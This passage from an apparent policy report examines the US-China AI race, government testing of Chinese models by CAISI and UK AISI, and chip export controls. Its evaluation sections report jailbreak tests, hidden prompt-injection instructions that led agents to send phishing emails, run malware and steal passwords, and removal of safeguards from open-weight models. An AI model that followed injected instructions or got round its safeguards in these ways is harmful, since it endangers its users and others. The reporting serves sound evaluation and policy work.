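where *α* is the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profits and *β* the rate at which its rival's progress lowers them. If *α* − *β* is 20% a year and safety research moves at half of top speed, racing must carry a risk of more than 10% a year before restraint pays.

A firm that prefers restraint will hold back only if it trusts its rival to do the same. Fudenberg and Koh find that at low risk the firms race, at high risk racing cannot last, and in between either outcome is possible. Restraint is harder when firms hide new capabilities until release, because one can build a lead before its rival can respond. The best argument in this literature for a binding rule is that the firms in their model care only about lost profits, not harm to others, so at moderate risk they may race when the public would want them to stop.

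People in a laboratory version of the race responded to their rivals. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, analysed the choices of 338 participants who played in pairs. In each round, a player chose safe development and moved one step, or chose unsafe development and moved one and a half. Unsafe development also paid more immediately, but it increased the player's risk of a setback after winning or drawing, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%.

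Raising the maximum from 60% to 90% did not significantly change how often people chose the unsafe option, and neither did their general attitude to risk. The experiment was designed to test these two effects. Further exploration of the data showed that an opponent's unsafe choice nearly doubled the odds of an unsafe choice in the next round. Players who were behind also tended to take more risks, though this was statistically significant in only some versions of the analysis. The setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk, so the experiment is weak evidence of how people behave when a disaster would hit everyone.

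### How dangerous experts think the race is

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries between September and November 2025. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. Of the 272 experts, 214 completed all three rounds. For each of 24 risks within their expertise, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic (for example, more than a million deaths or more than 100 billion dollars in losses).

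One of the 24 risks was competitive dynamics, defined as developers or states racing for advantage and so becoming more likely to release unsafe systems. It tied for the highest expected severity, at 3.49 out of 5, with dangerous AI capabilities and with weapons and cyberattacks. The experts gave it, on average, a 16.6% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if organisations went on as they were, and a 7% chance with "pragmatic" and cost-effective efforts to reduce the risk. This was one of the largest drops in the survey.

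The drop suggests that experts think moderate rules could do a lot of good, although the survey did not specify the measures and each expert may have imagined different ones. The 16.6% may partly reflect who was surveyed, since people who study AI risks may be more worried than other experts, and specialists tend to give higher probabilities of extreme events than forecasters with good records. A loss of 100 billion dollars would also count as a catastrophe, even if nobody died. The survey covered the danger of racing but not whether racing removes safety rules. Saeri and colleagues argue separately that it can, because competition tempts developers to press governments for weaker regulation.

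### Rules made during the race

US states have passed new AI safety laws since 2025, which would be unlikely if rivalry mainly destroyed rules. California passed SB 53 less than three months after the Senate rejected a proposed ban on state AI laws, and New York passed its own law on frontier models days after Trump's order against state regulation. State legislators answer to voters who worry about AI, and they don't have to manage relations with China.

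The federal government's change of course is harder to explain on this view, because the administration that repealed Biden's order in the name of the race has since turned to testing while the race continues. Concern about what the newest models can do seems to have outweighed some of the fear of falling behind. That concern also affected companies. Fudenberg and Koh report that after Amodei called for a slower pace in September 2026, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk expressed support, and more than 1,300 computer scientists asked the American government to back the tools needed for an international slowdown. Later that autumn, economists applied a race model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026).

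Rivalry can even give a government a reason to test AI models, since it wants to know what its rival's models can do and whether its own could be stolen or misused. It is more accurate to say that competition removes rules while the danger seems distant and makes them harder to keep, but does not stop frightened governments from writing new ones. The rules that survive may be the ones that cause little delay.

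### Whether restraint moves the danger elsewhere

Opponents of restraint reply that if a rule binds only one side, less careful developers will do the work instead. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) expresses this as a formula in which a country's security equals its own AI capability minus a multiple of its rival's. Under this formula, a country that pauses alone becomes less secure, but the formula gives this result because it leaves out accidents. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes that racing is always the best choice, partly because one country's racing makes others more likely to race.

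The concern is well founded for companies. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that developers who delay a model for more testing may lose customers to less cautious competitors. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that even well-meaning developers will disagree about what is safe, so the least cautious may determine the outcome.

The effect of a rule therefore depends heavily on how much work would move elsewhere. Suppose a rule halves the risk from the developers it covers, while developers elsewhere are three times as risky as the covered ones were before the rule. If a tenth of the work moves, the total risk from the work originally covered falls by a quarter. If a third moves, it rises by a third. The break-even point is one fifth. A pause of a year or more by one country might drive away that much frontier development, but a duty to test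 a model before release probably would not, because data centres and skilled staff are hard to move and a developer that leaves may still have to obey the rule to sell in that market. The calculation also assumes that developers elsewhere are less careful. For China, this has to be shown case by case, since Baidu waited half a year for regulatory approval.

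## Whether government evaluations measure danger or rank national rivals

A government can check how careful a rival country's developers are by testing their models alongside domestic ones. The American testing centre has published such comparisons since September 2025, and they are some of the best public evidence on how dangerous Chinese models are. But the government also wants the centre to help American companies win, and its assessments mix tests of danger with tests of who is ahead.

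### One centre, three names

The Commerce Department created the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 at President Biden's direction, according to Mitchell's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026). The institute worked with its British counterpart on pre-release testing, according to NIST's list of the centre's publications. In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), complaining of regulation "under the guise of national security" and saying that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards". A few days earlier, he had said of AI, "We're not going to regulate it," according to ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. Testing continued, but only with companies that agreed to it. NIST (2025) described the renamed centre as industry's "primary point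 of contact" with the government.

Since 2025 the centre, which tests for cyber and biological dangers, has also had the task of securing American "dominance" of international standards. According to its page at NIST, it must resist "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments and look for backdoors (hidden ways into a system) in adversaries' models. These jobs can conflict, because publishing a serious fault in a leading American model would give foreign regulators a reason to restrict it.

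On 29 September 2026 Trump ordered the executive branch to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to the Department of Commerce. The latest change of name followed from that order and had little to do with the centre's work.

CAISI is small and politically exposed. In April 2026 the White House removed its new head, Collin Burns, after four days. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* links the removal partly to the White House's hostility towards Anthropic, where Burns had worked. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that Burns's replacement, Chris Fall, soon announced wider testing agreements with companies. The Commerce Department then deleted the part of its website that described agreements with xAI, Google and Microsoft, without saying why. CAISI had about 15 million dollars for the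 year, while UK AISI had almost six times as much money and more than three times as many staff.

### What the centre published about Chinese models

The series began on 30 September 2025 with DeepSeek's models R1, R1-0528 and V3.1. CAISI compared them with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4 on 19 benchmarks (fixed sets of test tasks). According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the best American model solved over 20% more of the software engineering and cyber tasks than V3.1, DeepSeek's best.

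CAISI also tested the models with a common jailbreak, a prompt designed to get round a model's safeguards. R1-0528 then responded to 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. In another test, CAISI hid malicious instructions in material that AI agents had to read during a task. Agents running on R1-0528 were 12 times as likely to follow those instructions as agents running on American frontier models. In the simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole passwords.

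The same announcement reported that one American model, which Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) identifies as GPT-5 mini, performed about as well as V3.1 for 35% less money. It also reported that downloads of DeepSeek's models had risen by nearly 1,000% since January, and that the models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American ones.

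In November 2025 CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on eight benchmarks and judged it the most capable Chinese model at the time of its release. The model solved 40% of the tasks in Cybench, a hacking benchmark, while GPT-5 solved 73.5%, but it beat every American model in the comparison on one set of mathematics problems. When testers asked it political questions, it agreed with about 26% of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points in Chinese and 7% in English. CAISI also found that Kimi K2 Thinking had a tenth as many downloads in its first month as DeepSeek R1 did.

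CAISI (2026) next evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, comparing it with GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 mini and Opus 4.6 on nine benchmarks, and reported in May 2026 that it was about eight months behind the American frontier. This time the Chinese model did well on cost. It was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks than GPT-5.4 mini, the American model closest to it in price and ability, and ranged from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive. The published assessment did not cover safeguards, hijacking or politics.

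CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) has much more on danger. The testers tried 31 publicly known hijacking attacks on the model, and none succeeded. When they used software to search for new attacks, GLM-5.2 held out longer than other open-weight models, but not as long as the closed American ones. It refused most of 30 cyber requests with an openly malicious purpose, even when the testers added the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. But it never refused to build exploits (programs that take advantage of a software flaw) when the testers stated no malicious purpose. It also answered sensitive questions about biology much more often than American models did.

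The assessment gives these scores, as percentages:

| Benchmark | What it tests | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Building exploits for a web browser | 21.4 | not tested | 40.7 | 57.2 |
| CTF-Archive | Hacking puzzles | 39.3 | 32 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
| PortBench | Rewriting programs in another language | 41.7 | 43.8 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing real software faults | 75.3 | 73.6 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
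| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | 91.4 | 90.4 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
| SMT 2025 | Advanced school mathematics | 97.8 | 95.7 | 98.7 | 95.0 |

On 23 July 2026 the American and British centres, CAISI and UK AISI, published a joint test of Moonshot's Kimi K3. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* gives the model a score of 32% on ExploitBench, against 24% for GLM-5.2. The leading American models averaged 76.2%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Those models took full control of the target in an average of 20 of the 41 tasks, while Kimi K3 did not do so in any.

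The centres also had the models attack The Last Ones, a simulated company network with about 20 computers. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. Kimi K3 finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying. The network had no defenders and was built with a way in, so the result applies to small, poorly protected companies rather than banks.

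Kimi K3 was weaker at hacking than its general scores implied, and The Decoder suggests Anthropic's filters as a possible reason. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, had accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on the outputs of Anthropic's Fable model. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so Moonshot would have had few such answers to copy. If this is right, the filters also made a Chinese model less dangerous, but Moonshot may instead have done less cyber training.

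The centre has since published an item on GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released on 14 August.

### How a score becomes months

CAISI calculates how far behind a model is with item response theory, a method from the study of human exams. Each model has an ability *θ* and each task a difficulty *δ*. The model's chance of solving the task is

*p* = 1 / (1 + *e*^(*δ* − *θ*)).

A model has a one-half chance of succeeding at a task when its ability equals the task's difficulty. A computer program finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results. CAISI then converts ability to a scale on which an extra 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten.

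On this scale, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, Opus 4.6 999 and GPT-5.5 1,260. If V4 Pro has an even chance of solving a task, the formula gives Opus 4.6 a 76% chance and GPT-5.5 a 93% chance.

CAISI converts points into months by looking at when American models reached the same ability. V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier. CAISI also draws a straight line through each country's record-setting models over time, and the American line runs roughly eight months ahead of the Chinese one.

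A lag measured in months can hide a large difference in ability. If American models improve by 50 points a month, a model eight months behind trails by 400 points, and its odds of solving a task are a tenth of the leader's. If the pace doubles, the same lag means 800 points and a hundredth of the odds. Something like this happened with hacking in 2026. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6, which was four months older, but Mythos Preview had moved the frontier well beyond both in April.

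The figure also depends on CAISI's decision to give equal weight to cyber, software engineering, science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. The Chinese models are nearly level with the American ones in mathematics and far behind in cyber, so a comparison based only on mathematics would have shown a much smaller gap. CAISI chose its benchmarks before it saw V4 Pro's results, so it is unlikely to have picked them to embarrass DeepSeek. But the separate cyber figure is a better measure of danger than the combined figure, which measures competition.

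### Which results are about danger

A model adds to catastrophic risk if it can do something very harmful and people who want to do harm can get its help. CAISI's tests of attack capability measure the first condition, and American models rank as the most dangerous on nearly all of them. The Commerce Department reads the same scores as proof of American success, although a model that does worse on cyber tasks is less useful to a criminal. Lutnick said of the first assessment that DeepSeek was "trailing far behind" and that this weakness showed why relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted".

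Chinese open-weight models are a concern mainly because anyone who downloads one can remove its safeguards. Suppose an American model can complete 76% of attack tasks, but its safeguards stop 95% of criminals' attempts to use it. Criminals would then succeed about 4% of the time. If they instead used an open-weight model that can complete only 32% of the tasks, and removed its safeguards, they would succeed 32% of the time. In this example, the American model is safer as long as its safeguards stop at least 58% of attempts.

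Refusal tests mean more for closed models than for open ones. CAISI's report describes its results for open-weight models as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse them, since it tried only prompts. A high refusal rate still deters casual misuse and shows that the developer made an effort, but it would not stop a determined group with the weights and some technical skill. The biology test also measured only whether a model gave detailed answers, not whether they were correct.

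Hijacking mostly endangers the people who use a model. A company whose agent sends its passwords to a thief has good reason to choose another model, and a government department has even more reason. The hijacking finding supports Lutnick's warning about DeepSeek's 2025 models but not a warning about foreign AI in general, since the known attacks that CAISI tried on GLM-5.2 the following year all failed.

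A model's cost and adoption are usually measures of competitiveness, but they can also affect how dangerous it is. A cheap model lets a criminal attack more targets for the same money, and a weak safeguard matters more when millions of people have the model. CAISI compared prices across general benchmarks, as a buyer would, rather than using cost and adoption figures to assess these risks. Its assessment of GLM-5.2 also reports Z.ai's revenue and stock market value.

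Agreement with Chinese state narratives has no clear connection to mass harm. A model that repeats the party's line on Taiwan may mislead its users, and a government may reasonably want to know that, but it isn't evidence of whether the model would help someone make a weapon. The later assessments include less political testing. Those of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 have none, and the Kimi K3 assessment covers only cyber attacks.

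### Eric Hartford's criticism

Eric Hartford called the 2025 assessment "a political hit piece disguised as science" in *The Demonization of DeepSeek*. Hartford has a stake in open weights because he makes models with the usual refusals removed, but several of his objections can be checked.

Hartford points out that CAISI found no backdoors, spyware or data theft in DeepSeek's models. NIST's announcement does not claim otherwise. It lists weak resistance to attack and political censorship as the risks. Hartford's point is a better reply to people who read espionage into the findings, though Lutnick encouraged that reading by talking of "adversary AI".

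Hartford also accuses the testers of confusing DeepSeek's own app, which sends users' messages to servers in China, with copies that people run on their own computers. But CAISI ran downloaded models itself for the security tests, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*. Hartford invites readers to run a copy and see that it sends nothing over the internet. That check works for a model that only chats, but an agent that can read and send email might still follow a hidden instruction to send someone a password, even when the model runs on the user's own computer.

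Hartford mistakenly writes that the American government gave no method for its claim that DeepSeek's models "cost more per token", meaning per small piece of text. CAISI compared the cost of doing similar work, and its full report explains why it chose the American model and what the comparison leaves out, according to Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*. Seven months later, however, V4 Pro was usually cheaper than its American counterpart.

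Hartford's criticism of what CAISI left out is stronger. The comparison included only one American open-weight model, gpt-oss, and none from Meta or the French company Mistral. With more open-weight models, CAISI could have shown how much of DeepSeek's weakness was common to such models and how much was specific to DeepSeek. CAISI also tested for Chinese political narratives but ran no equivalent test for American ones. That would be odd in a neutral study of political bias, though it makes sense for an agency instructed to study adversaries.

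Hartford's last objection is that outsiders cannot repeat private benchmarks. But private benchmarks also have an advantage, because a developer cannot train its model on tasks it has never seen. PortBench, which is private, is one of the tests on which V4 Pro did much worse than on the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report.

The later assessments give Chinese developers some protection against unfair treatment. CAISI used Z.ai's recommended settings for GLM-5.2, including a special prompt without which its mathematics scores were 5 to 10% lower. It also reproduced some of Z.ai's published results to check that the model was working properly. But in the safeguard tests, American models had all the filters that protect their public versions, while the Chinese models ran without added filters, as they would on a user's own computer. This is realistic for someone who downloads GLM-5.2, but it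 may be unfair to the version that Z.ai hosts for its customers, which CAISI did not test.

### A British check

UK AISI made its own estimate in July 2026. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the best open-weight models four to seven months behind closed ones, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025. It covers only hacking. The testers find an older closed model with about the same results and count the months between the two releases, rather than using a trend line.

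The evaluators gave each model 70 short tasks, from puzzles for a technically minded beginner to problems for people with more than ten years' experience in cybersecurity. GLM-5.2 did as well as Opus 4.6, released four months earlier, and V4 Pro did as well as Opus 4.5, released five months earlier. The gap was wider on the long attack on the simulated network. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older, while V4 Pro fell short of a model seven months older that had not been among the leaders in hacking.

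The British and American centres reached the same result for GLM-5.2's hacking ability, using largely different tasks. Britain has less to gain from showing that American companies are ahead, which makes the matching result more reassuring. But it is only a partial check, because the two centres have an agreement to share research and testing, and Britain is an American ally. UK AISI also has not tested the other fields in CAISI's eight-month figure, and it thinks it slightly underestimated the open-weight models because it made no special effort to maximise their performance.

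UK AISI instead treats the gap it measures as the time defenders have to repair their systems before anyone can download a model with today's best hacking abilities and no safeguards. On this reading, a shrinking gap is bad for everyone, including the Chinese companies that criminals might attack. UK AISI also treats cost as part of the danger. On tasks that both models solved every time, Opus 4.5 cost 12.50 dollars per task and V4 Pro cost 28 cents.

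### Chinese comparisons with American models

Chinese developers publish comparisons too, and these deserve the same scrutiny. DeepSeek's figures put V4 Pro about level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were two months old, while CAISI's put it level with a model eight months old. The difference comes mostly from the choice of tasks. CAISI got the same result as DeepSeek on the science questions both used, but it found V4 Pro weaker at hacking, abstract reasoning and unfamiliar programming work, which DeepSeek's report had not covered in the same way.

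Z.ai ranked GLM-5.2 between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 at coding, but CAISI found that it scored well below the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench. Z.ai published no results on the model's hacking ability, vulnerability to hijacking or safeguards, so its comparison was entirely about competition, while CAISI's also covered the dangers.

Z.ai announced that GLM-5.3 was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that it would hold back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen the model's safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). It also published scores close to those of leading American models at finding software flaws, as eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026) reports. The announcement both warned of the model's danger and advertised its abilities. Two weeks is a short delay for a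 release that nobody can reverse, but a developer indifferent to safety would not have bothered to wait.

The safety benchmark from a think tank under China's industry ministry also tests political content. Its "sensitive politics" category mirrors CAISI's count of Chinese Communist Party narratives. A model that always repeated Beijing's position on Taiwan would pass the Chinese test and fail the American one, but neither result would show whether the model could help start an epidemic.

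### Executive Order 14409 and the pause in publication

In June 2026 the American government began to move its most sensitive AI testing out of public view. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), directs several agencies to create a classified process for measuring how well AI models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which conducts electronic spying and protects secret government networks, decides whether a model is capable enough to count as a "covered frontier model".

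The rest of the scheme is voluntary. A developer can ask whether its unfinished model is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days (an earlier draft reportedly allowed 90) before sharing the model with other trusted partners. The government and the developer then choose which partners get early access, so that companies running hospitals, banks or power grids can find and fix their weaknesses first. The order states that it does not authorise compulsory licensing or approval of new models.

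This rule is about danger, and its test of hacking ability applies to American models as much as foreign ones. But the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the scheme could miss important models if developers refuse to take part, if the definition is too narrow or if 30 days is too short. Some members of Congress have proposed compulsory testing instead. The definition also depends on cyber ability alone, so it would not cover a model that was mediocre at hacking but very helpful to someone making a biological virus.

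A week after Trump signed the order, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while the government implemented the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, summarising that report, names Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, as one of the officials. CAISI would continue to test models and share the results inside the government. According to Transformer, CAISI appears to have tested Anthropic's newest model days before the government restricted access to it that June, but the results seem to have had little influence on the decision.

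Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, objected in a letter of 26 June, asking the White House to let CAISI publish as much as possible because open findings help other researchers (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). He also praised CAISI for showing how Chinese models compare with American ones and for helping businesses "avoid unsafe Chinese platforms". Here competition favoured openness, because a government that wants customers to distrust a rival's product has to tell them what is wrong with it.

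The pause was short for Chinese models. CAISI finished its work on GLM-5.2 on 8 July and published it on 17 July (CAISI, 2026). The joint assessment of Kimi K3 followed six days later, and then the item on GLM-5.3. By 13 August the centre's publications were mostly about danger, and that day Ro Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman, asked Lutnick why it had stopped publishing information on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models.

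These publications use American models as the standard that Chinese models fall short of, and none is an assessment of an American model. This is close to what critics of the leading companies would predict. The comparison doesn't entirely flatter American models, because the tables show how well they can attack a network once testers switch off their filters. But the publications don't report which faults a government found in those models. Transformer found that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic published with GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities discovered by UK AISI and none discovered by CAISI.

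### What secrecy does to trust

Evaluators have good reasons to keep some tests secret. A published hacking task can end up in the next model's training data, after which a high score proves little. A detailed account of how a model broke into a network may also help others do it. These are stronger reasons to hide the tasks, and sometimes the methods of attack, than to hide the results, since a company or foreign government that learns a model can break into a network learns little about how to do it.

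Outsiders can't correct results they can't see. When UK AISI and CAISI tested GLM-5.2 on similar abilities, a large disagreement would have shown that one of them had made a mistake. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% on ExploitBench in CAISI's own assessment and 24.4% in the joint one two weeks later, which suggests that a gap of three points doesn't mean much. If only the NSA knows a model's score, nobody outside the government can make these comparisons.

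Secrecy also lets a government choose what to reveal. It could announce that a Chinese model had crossed its threshold without disclosing that an American model had crossed it months earlier. People may suspect this even if officials have never done it. The Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) argues that the administration's openness to outside interests already undermines trust in its oversight of AI. Chinese officials have even less reason to believe a classified American result, so such a result can do little to calm a race between the two countries.

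The centre has already shown how to protect the tasks without hiding everything else. For V4 Pro, it committed to a set of benchmarks in advance, kept some of the tasks private, described what they measured and gave the margins of error. For Kimi K3, it shared the work with another government. It could report on American models in the same way, perhaps after giving developers time to fix any problems it found.

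CAISSI is also working on a better measure of danger than benchmark scores. It is taking public comments until 22 February 2027 on a draft guide to evaluating uplift, which is how much more someone can do with a model's help than without it. A published method would let other governments run the same test on American models, even if the NSA never released its own results.

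## Whether export rules reduce danger or only hold back a rival

Export controls act before a rival has trained a dangerous model, by denying it the chips it needs. A government that tests the finished model can only find out how dangerous it is. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and in June 2026 it used its export powers against an American company's models.

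### How a limit on chips limits models

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export control agency, gives each chip a score called total processing performance (TPP). This is roughly how many trillion operations the chip can do each second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H200 can do about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 15,800. A company needs a licence to send China a chip above the legal limit, and for the best chips BIS refuses by default.

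Fewer or slower chips mean smaller training runs. The total computation in a run is

*N* × *f* × *u* × *t*,

where *N* is the number of chips, *f* the operations each can do per second, *u* the fraction of that speed it reaches in practice and *t* the length of the run in seconds. Consider a run of 10^26 operations, a size that American rules have used to mark out the most powerful models. If the chips work at 40% of their top speed for 100 days, the run needs about 29,000 H200s. It needs about 195,000 H20s, a weaker chip that Nvidia designed to stay within the limits. A developer with only 29,000 H20s would have to wait almost two years for the result.

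Using a trained model depends more on how quickly a chip can read its memory, and the H20 does this nearly as fast as the H200. A limit on processing speed alone therefore slows training much more than it slows use.

| Chip | TPP | Memory speed (GB per second) | Licence policy for China since January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | about 2,400 | 4,000 | Case by case |
| Nvidia H200 | about 15,800 | 4,800 | Case by case |
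| AMD MI325X | about 20,900 | 6,000 | Case by case |
| Nvidia B200 | about 36,000 | 8,000 | Presumption of refusal |

The Bureau of Industry and Security has justified the chip controls by pointing to electronic warfare, radar, signals interception and mass surveillance. These uses matter in a rivalry between armed states, but they are mostly not catastrophic risks as safety researchers use the term. The controls could reduce catastrophic risks mainly through delay. If a Chinese developer is going to publish the weights of a model that can break into hospital networks, a six-month delay gives hospitals more time to repair their systems. A government with fewer chips can also run fewer AI agents at once, which would limit the size of an automated attack.

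Export controls do nothing to prevent accidents with American models and could make them more likely. Factories can make only a limited number of advanced chips, so a chip that Nvidia cannot sell to China may go to an American developer instead. That would move computing power to the United States without reducing the total. Speeding up the leader is a poor way to reduce the risk of losing control of the most advanced models, unless the leader uses its advantage to slow down.

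### From a list of chips to a map of the world

The October 2022 rule was the first in a series that kept China from buying chips above certain performance thresholds, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) document *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). The rule also restricted chipmaking equipment. At first the limit on chips combined processing performance with the speed of the links between them, so Nvidia sold Chinese customers the A800 and H800, which had slower links. DeepSeek used 2,048 H800s to train V3, the model on which it built R1. BIS dropped the link-speed test in October 2023, and Nvidia responded with the H20.

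In its last days, in January 2025, the Biden administration extended the controls to the whole world with the AI Diffusion Rule. The United States and 18 close allies could buy chips almost freely, while countries under American arms embargoes, including China, could expect to be refused. Most other countries, such as Poland, India and Israel, could each import the equivalent of about 50,000 Nvidia H100 chips through 2027. That would be more than enough for one training run of 10^26 operations.

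The rule let data-centre operators buy more chips, including the best ones, if they qualified as trusted buyers by accepting "certain safety and security mitigations", as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* puts it. Operators had to protect their buildings and networks and vet their staff. Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* reports that the rule also created the first export controls on the weights of closed models. These controls applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations.

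These conditions addressed a real danger, because anyone who steals a model's weights can remove its safeguards. They also resembled the exchange of chips for checks that Baker and colleagues suggest. But the rule did not require buyers to test their models for dangerous abilities, and it exempted weights that a developer had already published. It also helped American cloud companies, because a single approval let them build in many countries if they kept at least half of their computing power in the United States.

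American chip companies and foreign governments protested. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. It did not formally repeal most of the rule, including the controls on model weights, until November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). By then, companies had spent eighteen months unsure which parts still applied, and the government had not replaced the security conditions with an equivalent worldwide set.

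### What a paid licence implies

In April 2025 the Trump administration began requiring licences for the H20 as well. In July it decided to allow sales again, and in August Nvidia and AMD agreed to pay the government 15% of their revenue from the licensed chips they sold in China. Nvidia sold few H20s under this arrangement because the Chinese government rejected them.

Trump went further in December 2025 by agreeing to sales of the much stronger H200. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) then replaced the presumption of refusal with case-by-case review for chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and a memory speed below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Some of its conditions concern misuse. The buyer must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely, the exporter must list remote users from China,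 Russia and several other countries, and the sale must not break existing bans on military use.

Other conditions protect American buyers. The exporter must show that the sale will not delay any American order or take up factory capacity that could serve American customers. For any chip model, it may ship to China no more than half the number it has shipped to customers in the United States. BIS says it wants to ensure that China's computing capabilities "do not exceed the capabilities or supply capacity of the United States", which is a goal about who is ahead. As with the Diffusion Rule, no condition requires the buyer to find out whether its AI models can help people make weapons.

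Before each shipment goes to China, an independent American laboratory must also test a sample from it in the United States. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so the chips cross the Pacific twice, and the US government charges a 25% tariff when they arrive in America, according to a Reuters report in Ya Libnan's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, which may explain why the government collects the money when the chips enter the country. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of these products to China in the three months to late October 2026. If the tariff applied to the full price, the government would have received about $600 million.

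The tariff is hard to reconcile with a security rationale, because it does not make a chip any less useful for training a hacking model. If the sale is safe, the government had no security reason to forbid it, and if it is dangerous, the revenue would have to outweigh the danger. If three months of sales raised the probability of a trillion-dollar catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points, the expected loss would be $1 billion, more than the tariff would bring in. People all over the world would share that loss, while the US Treasury would keep the revenue.

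A 25% charge on Nvidia's chip sales to China is unlikely to deter companies that urgently need computing power, so it probably won't reduce harm the way a pollution tax does. Supporters of the sales argue that they keep Chinese developers dependent on American hardware and take business from Huawei, Nvidia's main Chinese competitor. The charge works against that aim by making Nvidia's chips more expensive. It makes more sense as the government's share of a commercial deal.

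Other evidence also suggests that commerce and diplomacy shaped the licensing. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, pressed staff to approve H200 sales faster. BIS has added no one to its export blacklist since October 2025, the longest gap since 2008, according to figures from the think tank CSIS in S&P Global (2026). In December 2025 the administration paused plans to punish China for hacking American telephone networks because officials feared that sanctions would upset a trade deal, according to CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed*. The government still withheld Nvidia's Blackwell chips, such as the B200, which have more than twice the H200's processing power.

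### Where the chips went

The best data on the licences are the government records that the chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee published in November 2026 (announced in *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License*, 2026). Nvidia and AMD had asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China, and BIS had approved more than 879,000. The approved buyers included Alibaba and Tencent, which the American military lists as Chinese military companies. If all the approved chips were H200s, they could do 30 training runs of 10^26 operations at the same time. By comparison, Kessler told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year.

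Most of the approved chips did not reach China quickly. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) reports that the entries in the records, which cover December 2025 to May 2026, are labelled "Approved, not shipped". The Star's *Trump says he discussed AI guardrails, Nvidia's chips with Xi* reports that Chinese companies had placed orders in the spring but then told Nvidia they could not complete them. Trump said China had declined the chips because "they want to develop their own".

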